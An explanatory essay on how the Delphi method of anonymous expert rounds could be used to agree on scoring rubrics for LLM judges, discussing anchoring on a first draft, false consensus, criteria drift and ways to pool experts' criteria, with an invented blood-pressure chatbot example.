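# Using Delphi rounds to agree on rubrics for LLM judges, and the pull of the first draft

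## What the Delphi method is and why a judge's rubric needs agreement

The Delphi method surveys experts in rounds. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, receive a summary of the whole panel's answers, and then answer again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s for forecasting. Medical researchers now use it to agree on guidelines and checklists. It could also be used to write the scoring rules for an LLM judge.

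An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems according to written instructions. Developers use these judges when no program can check an answer exactly, as with medical advice or legal analysis. The instructions usually contain a rubric, which sets out the criteria the judge applies, with their wording, scales, examples and weights. Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) observe in *MultEval* that a single person often writes these criteria, which then reflect that person's assumptions and priorities. Colleagues who revise the rubric later start from that person's list.

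### What a judge does with a rubric

In this invented example, a patient writes to a chatbot: "My blood pressure at home is 165 over 100 and I have had a headache for two days. Should I take an extra tablet?" A clinician drafts this rubric for the reply, with weights from 1 to 9.

| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | Names the warning signs that call for emergency care | 9 |
| B | Warns against changing the dose without asking the prescriber | 7 |
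| C | Asks which other medicines the patient takes | 5 |
| D | Explains the advice in plain language | 3 |

The judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that puts each criterion to the model in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on another. If all the weights are positive, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

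One reply lists the warning signs and tells the patient not to change the dose, but it uses dense jargon and asks no questions. It meets criteria A and B and scores 16 out of 24, or 67%. A second reply leaves out the warning signs but does everything else, and scores 15 out of 24, or 63%. If the weight of criterion C rises from 5 to 7, the same replies score 16 and 17 out of 26, and the judge ranks the one without warning signs higher.

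Real rubrics are longer, and some subtract points. *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, uses 23 criteria in eight categories and takes off five points for failing one of its safety criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10 and reserved weights of 8 to 10 for criteria a response must meet to address the question.

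### Where experts part ways

Another clinician might add a follow-up appointment to the list above, or remove plain language because it is a matter of style. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently write a weighted rubric for each of 823 patient encounters, to score notes that an AI system had drafted. When an LLM judge applied a rubric three times, its author's favorite note had to outscore their least favorite every time.

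Although the rubrics passed, they ranked notes differently. Shah and colleagues compared the rankings from each pair of rubrics using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across seven versions of the system, the median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. A tau of 0.5 means that, ties aside, two rubrics put three-quarters of the pairs of notes in the same order. The lowest values came from the later versions, whose notes mostly scored near the top and were hard to tell apart. However, clinicians could start from a pre-filled rubric, so rubrics written independently might agree even less.

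Model-written rubrics for coding show a similar result. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares three independently generated rubrics per task, each with about ten criteria. Across 400 proposed code changes, scores typically varied by 0.020 when the judge reused the same rubric and by 0.081 between rubrics, about four times as much. A team that only reruns its judge with the same rubric will therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

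Experts can also accept the same criterion but interpret it differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "talk to your doctor about your tablets" satisfies criterion B. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, documents a real case. A patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting, and the model gave sound but broad advice. The physicians disagreed about whether this could satisfy criteria that required specific emergency thresholds and home-management steps.

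Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 cases from OpenAI's health benchmark in which two or more physicians judged the same response on the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Rewording the criteria would probably help only a little, because differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the patient's question more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the variation was specific to the individual case. Panel members may therefore all approve a rubric and still apply it differently.

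A rubric's weights also need agreement, and leaving them out does not avoid the argument. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that with equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same quality more than once. In the blood-pressure rubric, the reply without warning signs would win under equal weights, by three criteria to two. Splitting "plain language" into "short sentences" and "no jargon" would increase its lead.

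People may disagree over any of these choices for different reasons. Chiang and colleagues, borrowing from a theory of consensus building, distinguish differences of meaning, mental model, information, goals and taste. Two clinicians at odds over criterion C may disagree about whether "medicines" includes herbal remedies (meaning). They may expect the judge to apply the criterion in different ways (mental model), or one may know of a drug interaction that the other does not (information). They may also want different things from the chatbot (goals), or rank thoroughness and brevity differently (taste). A missing fact can be supplied, but explanation may not resolve a difference in priorities. It is hard to tell the causes apart. When two members of the MultEval team sorted 40 model-written proposals for changing a criterion, their agreement was moderate for meaning and goals and close to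 chance for the other three.

Experts appear to agree far more when they are shown a finished rubric. *PRBench* reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether its rubrics were valid. That figure comes from other fields and measures something different from Shah and colleagues' tau, so the two are not directly comparable. But approving a list is easier than independently writing the same one, and reviewers who start from a colleague's draft are mostly approving it.

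### The four features of Delphi

Delphi's inventors wanted agreement without the distortions of a meeting. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the seven were economists. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the published account, gives the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

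In the RAND report *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey lists three features of the method: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four because they count iteration, the repeated answering, separately. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, since panellists don't know whose opinion they are reading. Iteration lets people change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback means that a facilitator, the person or team running the survey, decides what passes between panellists. Dalkey wanted this to keep out talk that serves personal or group interests and doesn't address the problem. The statistical response, usually a median of the final answers, gives every member a share in the result, and no last holdout has to give in.

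Here is how a plain three-round exercise would go for the blood-pressure rubric, following the classical procedure that Rowe and Wright describe.

In round one the panellists see no list. Five clinicians each write down what a good reply must contain, and the facilitator merges their suggestions into a single set. Say the result happens to be criteria A to D. In round two each clinician weights every criterion from 1 to 9 and adds a line of explanation. The facilitator works out the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the ratings, and sends them to everyone, along with the reasons of those whose ratings fell outside. In round three the clinicians rate again. For criterion C the ratings might run like this:

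| Panellist | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | 3 | 4 |
| General practitioner | 4 | 6 |
| Nurse | 7 | 7 |
| Cardiologist | 8 | 7 |
| Pharmacist | 9 | 8 |
| **Median** | 7 | 7 |
| **Middle half** | 4 to 8 | 6 to 7 |

The emergency physician had argued that answering a patient with a question wastes time if the patient needs an ambulance. The pharmacist had replied that common painkillers such as ibuprofen raise blood pressure, so safe advice depends on which medicines the patient takes. Both changed their weights slightly. The panel's weight for C is the median, 7.

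Most exercises depart from the classical form in the first round. The facilitator supplies a list of items, which saves everyone effort, and the panellists rate them. In an open first round, the panellists propose the items themselves. A seed draft is a list of criteria or weights that panellists see before recording their own views.

Variations like this one make it hard to judge Delphi as a whole. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, concluded that the conventional technique was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright concede that the studies conflict. They prefer to see Delphi as a loosely specified family of procedures, and comparing them can show which parts work. That view is more useful for a rubric, since a team can choose how to run its first round and what feedback to give.

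### Anchoring, convergence and false consensus

The reason to worry about a seed draft is anchoring, in which a value or text seen first influences later judgments more than the information it carries would justify. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

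People also anchor on the first steps of their own calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. This suggests that even the order of a list of criteria might matter.

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a colleague's draft carries information. If an experienced clinician gives criterion C a weight of 5, a less experienced one has some reason to move towards 5. Only movement beyond what that information justifies counts as anchoring, and the final ratings don't show how much of it occurred. Anchoring could change the judge's preference in the invented case. With the other weights as drafted, the judge prefers the reply with warning signs if the panel settles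 on 5 for criterion C, and the other reply if it settles on 7.

In the table above, the ratings for C show convergence, a fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next. Stability means that the distribution of answers changes little between rounds, whether or not the panel agrees. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, a Delphi study from 2025, distinguishes between them. Its organisers stopped the rounds once ratings no longer changed significantly, and only then checked whether the middle half of the ratings fell within one point on a five-point scale. They chose this rule to avoid forcing a consensus, so the rounds could end with the panel still divided. Rowe and Wright likewise call it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of consensus when panellists have fundamental grounds for differing.

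False consensus is agreement that comes from the procedure or from pressure to conform, without better reasons or information behind it. (Psychologists use "false consensus effect" for something unrelated, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views.) The emergency physician might raise her rating because she had forgotten about ibuprofen, in which case she has learned something, or because she is tired of being the outlier, in which case the panel has lost an objection. The spread of ratings shrinks by the same amount either way.

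Dalkey saw part of this difficulty in 1969. His experiments used almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa, where he could check whether feedback made a group more accurate. He separately discussed the weighting of objectives, which closely resembles the weighting of criteria and has no known answers to check against. He proposed three indirect signs that a panel's value judgments have some substance: individual answers should not be scattered arbitrarily, the panel should converge when it receives feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar results. These requirements are sensible, but a shared seed draft could produce all three signs by bunching the first answers together, giving the panel a point to converge on, and leading a second panel to the same place.

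Even sound agreement on a rubric does not guarantee that the judge will grade well. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model on 819 grading decisions from college chemistry with fixed criteria, and it matched the human graders 78% of the time. A judge can also apply a rubric exactly as written and still reward the wrong reply, as happens in the blood-pressure example when criterion C has a weight of 7.

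So a panel may agree on a rubric because of its merits or because everyone began from the same draft, and the agreed rubric may still score badly. Comparing the spread of ratings between rounds tests only for agreement. Detecting the draft's influence requires similar panels that start from different drafts, and checking the judge's accuracy requires real outputs on which experts have given their own verdicts. Each part of the Delphi process can reduce the first draft's influence or merely make the panel more comfortable with it.

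## How several reviewers revise judge criteria in practice

In the teams researchers have observed, people revised judge criteria in meetings and shared documents, without anonymity or formal rounds. Usually someone drafts the criteria, the team tries them on sample outputs, members propose edits, and a person with authority decides which edits to keep. Some teams do less; among the 19 practitioners van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap*, evaluation was sometimes only an informal "vibe check".

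### From draft to decision

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The three developers drafted the judge's criteria from "best practices" they found online, and realised the result was generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, with two teaching experts in each.

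The experts read and edited the draft in a shared document. Next they looked at chatbot replies alongside the judge's scores, and finally they talked to the chatbot themselves. Where they disagreed with the judge, they tried to clarify wording, refine scales and add context. These edits stayed minor, which Szymanski and colleagues attribute to the experts being unable to rerun the judge to see the effect of an edit. Talking to the chatbot brought no major structural changes either.

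The developers' draft kept its structure throughout. The experts may have anchored on it, or the draft may already have been sound, and no second group wrote criteria from scratch for comparison. One expert wanted to see the criteria before the workshop, to have time to relate them to their own work. The extra time would help, but the experts would then see the draft before forming their own views.

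Reviewers often don't have the final say over the list of criteria. Chiang and colleagues interviewed 10 people who had worked on evaluation teams, four in industry and six in academia. The teams had clear hierarchies: experts supplied requirements, and developers or project leads chose which ones to implement. One interviewee recalled that the developers "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". The people who write a draft may therefore also decide what to do about objections to it.

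Some practitioners recommend concentrating authority further. The hamel.dev article *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who listens to colleagues but has the last word. This avoids conflicting labels and long arguments, but a gap in the expert's first list of criteria remains unless a colleague notices it and the expert agrees.

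### MultEval's proposals and votes

Chiang and colleagues built a web tool, MultEval, so that more people could help write the criteria. An administrator uploads inputs and outputs and enters starting criteria. The judge marks each output as passing or failing each criterion. A member who objects to a criterion can rewrite it in a private sandbox and rerun the judge before showing anyone the change.

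Suppose the pharmacist on the blood-pressure panel notices that the judge passes a reply on criterion C, "asks which other medicines the patient takes", although the reply asks only about prescriptions. She adds "including over-the-counter and herbal medicines" to the criterion and reruns the judge, which now fails the reply. She submits the new wording as a proposal, with the reply attached. Her colleagues test the proposal, comment on it and like or dislike it as a vote. The administrator then accepts or rejects it and may overrule the vote. The tool can also show very different outputs first, so that members don't have to read near-duplicates.

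MultEval shows who wrote each criterion, and a timeline shows the role of everyone who changed it. Delphi hides this information. Chiang and colleagues want members to read an edit in the light of its author's expertise, but a junior colleague may hesitate to vote against the project lead. MultEval's private sandbox, however, would fit easily into a Delphi round.

Chiang and colleagues tried MultEval with one team of four pedagogy experts in a single 90-minute online session, using 26 replies that GPT-4o had written to lecturers' questions. Each expert first spent ten minutes writing criteria without seeing the others' lists, which resembles an open first Delphi round. The team then had half an hour to build a shared set in the tool. They chose to begin by comparing their lists and agreeing on a common vocabulary, which took another ten minutes. A group interview followed. The group had seven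 criteria, and one expert thought each member working alone would have had two or three.

The group agreed quickly. The few disputes were minor, such as whether criteria names should be descriptive or uniform. The group at first resisted having an administrator ("we're all equal") but appointed one when coordination became a chore. Some members expected the administrator to decide what went in, but the administrator saw the job as clerical and accepted the early proposals without review. The voting and approval steps were hardly tested.

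The experts were much less certain how specific the criteria should be. One wanted concrete examples, and another asked whether the judge needed a particular phrasing. The administrator suspected that wording made no difference to the judge, but they had no time to check this systematically. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the experts were reluctant to take strong positions because they could not predict how a change of wording would alter the judge's behaviour.

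That reluctance makes the quick agreement harder to interpret. People have little reason to argue over an edit when they cannot tell whether it matters. The experts said they would have been more likely to disagree if a criterion had made the judge behave in unintended ways or had clashed with their own experience.

Chiang and colleagues call the session a best case, because the four participants shared a profession, an employer and what one of them called an "ethos". They could talk on Zoom throughout, so they had little need for MultEval's comments and proposal history. They completed only a few rounds of revision. No other team did the same task without MultEval, so the session cannot show whether the tool improved the criteria.

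### Predicting what an edit will do

Other users have found judges just as hard to steer. For *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine an LLM's scores by chatting with an assistant that rewrote the scoring prompt. One wanted a local correction, but the model rescored everything. Another expected a broad effect, but only a few scores changed. A third asked why the same prompt now gave a different distribution of scores.

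A judge may ignore what a criterion means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of health criteria while leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma condition and 32.2% in the LLaMA condition. Some of these failures may come from faulty reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although they were checked manually. Stronger judges may also do better. Still, a panel could spend time debating a phrase that has no effect on the scores.

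*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and Gomez, 2026) found that, in essay scoring and instruction following, representative examples and added context raised agreement between people and judges, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. This supports the pedagogy expert who wanted examples, as long as they don't make the rubric unwieldy. But these results are averages, so a team has to rerun the judge to learn what a particular edit does.

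Revising the clauses that LLM judges disagree on may not bring the judges closer to human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other on one of three datasets, but agreed no more with human raters on any of them.

### Sorting disputes by kind

MultEval also tries to diagnose disputes by labeling each proposal with one of the five kinds of disagreement introduced earlier: meaning, mental model, information, goals or taste. It bases the label on what the member did. Rephrasing a highlighted passage suggests a disagreement about meaning or goals, attaching an existing output suggests one about information, and writing a new test case suggests one about mental models. Members can correct the label.

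A reliable diagnosis would help a Delphi facilitator, who could answer a difference of meaning with a definition and a difference of information with a fact. Chiang and colleagues tested the idea on the 40 model-written proposals mentioned earlier, which concerned a patient-intake chatbot. The two team members coded the proposals separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The team then checked how well a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, could reproduce the agreed labels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

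| Kind of disagreement | Two coders, before discussion | Model against the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Goals | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mental model | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Information | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Taste | −0.09 | 0.28 |

The model's higher figures for "information" and "mental model" are less reassuring than they look. The model was compared with labels that two people had negotiated after their initial agreement was near chance, and its instructions included definitions and worked examples refined during that negotiation.

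So a facilitator should not choose a remedy based on such a label. The facilitator can ask real panellists what would change their minds, which is not possible with 40 invented proposals. Chiang and colleagues likewise intend the labels to start a conversation.

Rao and Callison-Burch used keywords to group criteria and counted disagreements across 2,793 verdicts. The disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria that call for critical analysis, such as weighing strengths and limitations, 14–15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth, and 21.5% overall. These rates do not explain any particular dispute, and Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the rates do not show that rewriting would help. But they do suggest where a panel should look first for examples to discuss.

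### Criteria drift

Individual reviewers also change their own criteria over time. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes that come from looking at the outputs being graded. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades.

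Nine practitioners used EvalGen to evaluate a model that extracted up to three well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another had not considered whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading.

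Seven of the nine participants asked for EvalGen's suggested criteria before grading anything, so the suggestions served as their seed draft. Participants typically deleted some and added one or two of their own, and eight were pleased at how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. The study could not show whether the suggestions were good or had shaped what participants thought they wanted. The two who graded first found doing so useful, and one said it had turned up rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had not graded first thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before seeing suggestions.

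Later studies found much the same. Most of the 12 practitioners in Chopra and colleagues' study discovered their criteria gradually while reading outputs. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people to read 50 exchanges with a patient-intake chatbot and then write criteria for it. The participants could easily pick out bad replies but had trouble explaining what was wrong with them. One objected to a reply containing "it sucks" and could say only that replies "should not be like that". Such reviewers find it easier to give a verdict than a rule, which is a reason to collect verdicts first.

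These small studies of people thinking aloud cannot easily separate learning from ordinary inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to doing so. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear both times. The two ratings of that idea matched only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of mind.

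Much apparent drift may therefore be noise, and a clinician who moves a weight by one point between Delphi rounds might have done so without any feedback. Zhang and colleagues also found that the relative importance of their eight criteria stayed stable, but they had fixed the list in advance, so nobody could add a ninth. Their result doesn't show whether reviewers would discover that a criterion was missing, which is the change that matters most for a first draft.

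Drift can also make criteria worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who graded chatbot answers over two rounds merged several criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. It is also unclear whether relaxing the rule about proper nouns was an improvement. The two practitioners may have learned that the original rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it, in which case the outputs anchored their judgment, as a first draft can.

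### Whether outputs improve a rubric

Experiments with model-written rubrics can test this on a larger scale. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of rubric on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using the same judge. A model wrote one kind from the task and the original spreadsheet. The other came from a process that also examined an attempted solution. The judge passed 42.6% of wrong outputs with the first kind and 29.5% with the second. But the second process also had a better prompt and information from the reference solution, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the attempted solutions. Revising the rubrics against a single attempt did not improve the grading.

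Hasanbeig and colleagues also revised the same starting rubrics against solutions from three families of models. On the 27 tasks where they could compare coverage before and after this revision, the share of required corrections that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Revisions based on one attempt brought no such gain. AI reviewers then checked 19 of the revisions that only the varied solutions had prompted, and judged that 11 made the rubrics better, four made them worse and the rest were neutral. Some of the harmful revisions came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made. A panel that reads replies from a single chatbot runs the same risk, because a fault that appears in every reply can look normal.

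Testing a first-draft rubric on outputs seems to help more with finding missing criteria than with removing unnecessary ones. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), comparing responses produced criteria about evidence and practicality that human-written rubrics had lacked. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a rubric for research proposals that began with five items and gained others, including structure and literature synthesis, from experts' comments on texts. Across six other domains, this kind of refinement mainly improved coverage of a reference rubric, and in some it also added excessive or inappropriate criteria.

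### Graded examples between Delphi rounds

Delphi panelists who only rate criteria from 1 to 9 may never notice that they interpret a criterion differently. Grading the same replies would reveal these differences.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that example conversations helped mental-health experts write rules for a chatbot's behaviour, a task close to writing a rubric. The experts, who were observed over 15 weeks, spent much of their time on wording and complained that they could not see how their rules would work in practice. Their discussions grew richer once they had realistic conversations to read. For example, a message about dark thoughts led one expert to propose asking how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

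When panellists see the judge's scores also matters. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a researcher's note, warns that people who see the judge's score first tend to confirm it even when it is wrong. Szymanski and colleagues showed their experts scores and replies together, and MultEval displays the judge's verdicts beside the outputs. Panellists who grade first avoid this bias, though their criteria will still drift.

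For the blood-pressure rubric, the clinicians could start by grading a dozen replies alone, before seeing any criteria or verdicts from the judge. They would give each reply a pass or fail with a one-line explanation, then write their own criteria, which the facilitator would merge. In round two they would weight the merged criteria and apply them to the same replies. The feedback, given without names, would include the replies that divided the panel and those on which the judge disagreed with the majority. Before round three the facilitator would rerun the judge on each proposed rewording and report which verdicts changed.

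No study described here compares Delphi panels with and without graded examples, so the evidence for this design comes from other settings. The design also gives the panel more work. Szymanski and colleagues' experts found grading whole conversations so tedious that the developers took it over. A small, varied set of examples is therefore more realistic than a large one. It should include both good and bad replies, and they should come from several models so that the panel does not base its standard on one model's habits.

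The facilitator should also hold back some replies until the end, because a rubric revised around a dozen examples may fit only those. And the team needs to keep a record. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, includes questions about whether the criteria changed after the judge was tuned and what the stopping rule was. Saving the first list and every later version would answer the first question and also show which original criteria nobody challenged.

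## Who writes the first list of criteria

Besides using an open first round or a seed draft, a Delphi panel can get its first list of criteria by having each panellist write a full list in private. Someone then pools the lists and removes only the duplicates, whereas the facilitator of an open round also merges and rewords the answers. All three methods leave room for anchoring, but in different places.

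| What may be anchored | Open first round | Seed draft | Pooled private lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criteria exist | The questions suggest topics, and the facilitator decides which answers to combine | The draft's author decides, and panellists have to notice the gaps | Panellists decide, though each may get stuck on their own first ideas |
| Wording | The facilitator's | The author's | The panellists' own, except where two people wrote the same thing |
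| Order | The facilitator's | The author's | Up to whoever pools the lists |
| Initial weights | None before round two | Any that the draft contains | Panellists can set their own before seeing anyone else's |

By 2001, a ready-made list of items had largely replaced Delphi's original open round. This is still the norm in medical education research, where organisers usually write the items in advance and ask the experts to rate them and suggest more (Homberg, 2026, *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*). Practice varies more in nursing research. *Delphi Technique on Nursing Competence Studies*, a 2024 review, describes some studies that open with rating scales and a comment box, and others that open with interviews, group meetings or open questions.

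Rowe and Wright thought the open round was valuable because panellists may find a facilitator's questions unbalanced, incomplete or irrelevant. They had little evidence of its value, since none of the experiments they reviewed included one. The best evidence on how a ready-made list affects people comes from outside Delphi research.

### What panellists don't add

A draft list of criteria may shape what panellists propose even when a comment box lets them add anything, because in surveys the options offered strongly affect the answers. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job, either with five options or with none, and got very different results. On another question, about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves"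 when it was on a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it when there was no list. The list may have reminded people of something they valued, or just offered them a respectable answer.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports an experiment that is closer to writing a rubric. The researchers asked 158 MBA students to list their objectives in choosing a business school. Some started with a blank page, while others saw four sample objectives, including school reputation and school ranking. Everyone then went through a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked the ones they had already written down.

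The students who had started with a blank page ticked, on average, 7.9 objectives that they had failed to write down, as did those given category headings such as "personal costs". Those who had seen sample objectives ticked 10.8. The samples also didn't help students write significantly more objectives, once Bond and colleagues allowed for the four they had been given.

Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored people. Three of the four concerned the standing of the school or its faculty, so a more varied set might have done less harm. The participants were also students thinking about their own lives, and an experienced clinician may be harder to sidetrack. Still, a colleague who circulates criteria A to D for the blood-pressure rubric and asks "anything to add?" is doing much the same as the experimenters.

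The effect is hard to see in a real Delphi. *The Italian cross-cultural adaptation of the Social Vulnerability Index* describes a panel of 29 experts who received a questionnaire of 35 items in seven sections. They could reword or delete any item, rearrange the sections and propose new items. Sixteen items failed to reach the required level of agreement in the first round, but the experts proposed only three new ones. This could be because experts criticise what is on the page more readily than they notice what is missing. But three may also have been the right number. The experts had less reason to add items because they were adapting an existing questionnaire, and no second panel wrote a list from scratch for comparison.

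### Merging the answers to an open round

An open first round needs no draft, but somebody has to turn the answers into a list that people can rate, and that person gains much of the influence a draft author would have had.

A transport-planning exercise from the 1970s shows how much merging can involve. The organisers, who went on to test how false feedback moves ratings, showed participants a map, described a hypothetical transport scheme and asked each person to write up to five objectives on blank cards. The participants handed in 77. The organisers removed exact duplicates and statements they did not consider objectives, sorted the rest into groups and named nine goals. Participants could then add objectives, and a few did. For lack of time, the panel weighted only the nine goals, with the objectives listed underneath to explain them.

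Travel time, travel cost and congestion ended up under one goal, mobility, while disturbance during construction became a goal of its own. A participant who cared a lot about travel time and not at all about congestion could therefore give only a single number for both. The organisers chose these groups, although they had asked for specific objectives first because earlier experiments suggested that panels that start with general goals drift towards even more general ones.

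The same choice can decide which reply an LLM judge prefers. Suppose three clinicians on the blood-pressure panel write "asks about painkillers", "asks about herbal remedies" and "asks about other prescriptions". One facilitator merges these into criterion C, "asks which other medicines the patient takes", and the panel gives it a weight of 5. With the other weights as drafted, the reply with the warning signs wins by 16 points to 15, out of a possible 24.

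Another facilitator lists the three questions as separate criteria, and the panel gives each one 5 points. The total rises to 34. The reply with the warning signs still has 16 points, which is 47%, while its rival has 25, or 74%, if it asks all three questions. The judge now prefers the rival, although the panellists' views are the same.

De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*, ran a Delphi among editors of anaesthesia and pain journals. It began with open questions rather than prepared statements, and the editors could raise any issue. Forty-four of them answered. The two administrators who had written the questions coded the answers independently, then reconciled their codes to produce 61 statements.

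Even these open questions had some structure, covering general perspectives, ethics and authorship, acceptable use, disclosure and transparency, and anything else. The final document has nine statements on disclosure. The editors might well have raised disclosure unprompted, but the questions ensured that it came up.

A third reviewer, who had not seen the coders' work, checked that each item was a concise statement that people could rate. This guards against clumsy wording but might not catch an answer that the coders had misread or left out. A reviewer would have to go back to the editors' own words to find those errors.

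In the next round, 46 editors rated the statements. They accepted 45 statements, rejected none, and reached no consensus on the other 16. Their comments led to three more statements. In the final round, five statements failed to reach consensus, which left 59. If the coders had captured the panel's views faithfully, the editors should have rejected few statements. But the rules also made rejection difficult, because at least 70% of the editors had to give a statement one of the three lowest ratings on a nine-point scale. The lack of rejections is therefore weak evidence that the merging went well.

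### Pooling private lists

Pooling people's lists of criteria leaves the facilitator less to decide and makes up for how little any one person remembers. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes how Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, about what it should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the executives could correct their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives. Each executive named 14 on average, or 36%, and only one named more than half.

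When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted, but people easily approve a finished list. The 36% also depends on how finely Keeney divided the objectives, and he had prompted the executives with categories such as customers and shareholders. Even so, people who knew the business well and had good reason to be thorough left out most of what their colleagues mentioned. A rubric that starts from one executive's or clinician's list probably has similar gaps.

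Pooling works best when the panellists think of different criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had used such services to write criteria for a chatbot's answers in three scenarios per field. Participants first saw only the user's request, then three answers from different models. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, did the same task.

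One scenario was about a breakfast cereal. A dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10% for fibre and protein. One lay user wanted high-fibre foods, and another asked for price comparisons. GPT-4o's criterion was that the explanation "includes potential cereal substitutions".

The pattern held across most scenarios. Experts were specific about content, and the dietitians often wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. Lay users cared more about layout and plain explanations, and in mathematics they asked for diagrams, which none of the teachers did. GPT-4o mostly turned keywords from the request into general criteria, but only its criteria covered whether the explanation suited the student's school year. Newer models may well draft better criteria.

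A panel of only clinicians might never propose criterion D, plain language, which patients might propose at once. If a facilitator carelessly merged all the cereal criteria into "recommends healthier alternatives", everyone would probably approve it, but the new criterion would leave out the prices and the thresholds that a judge could check.

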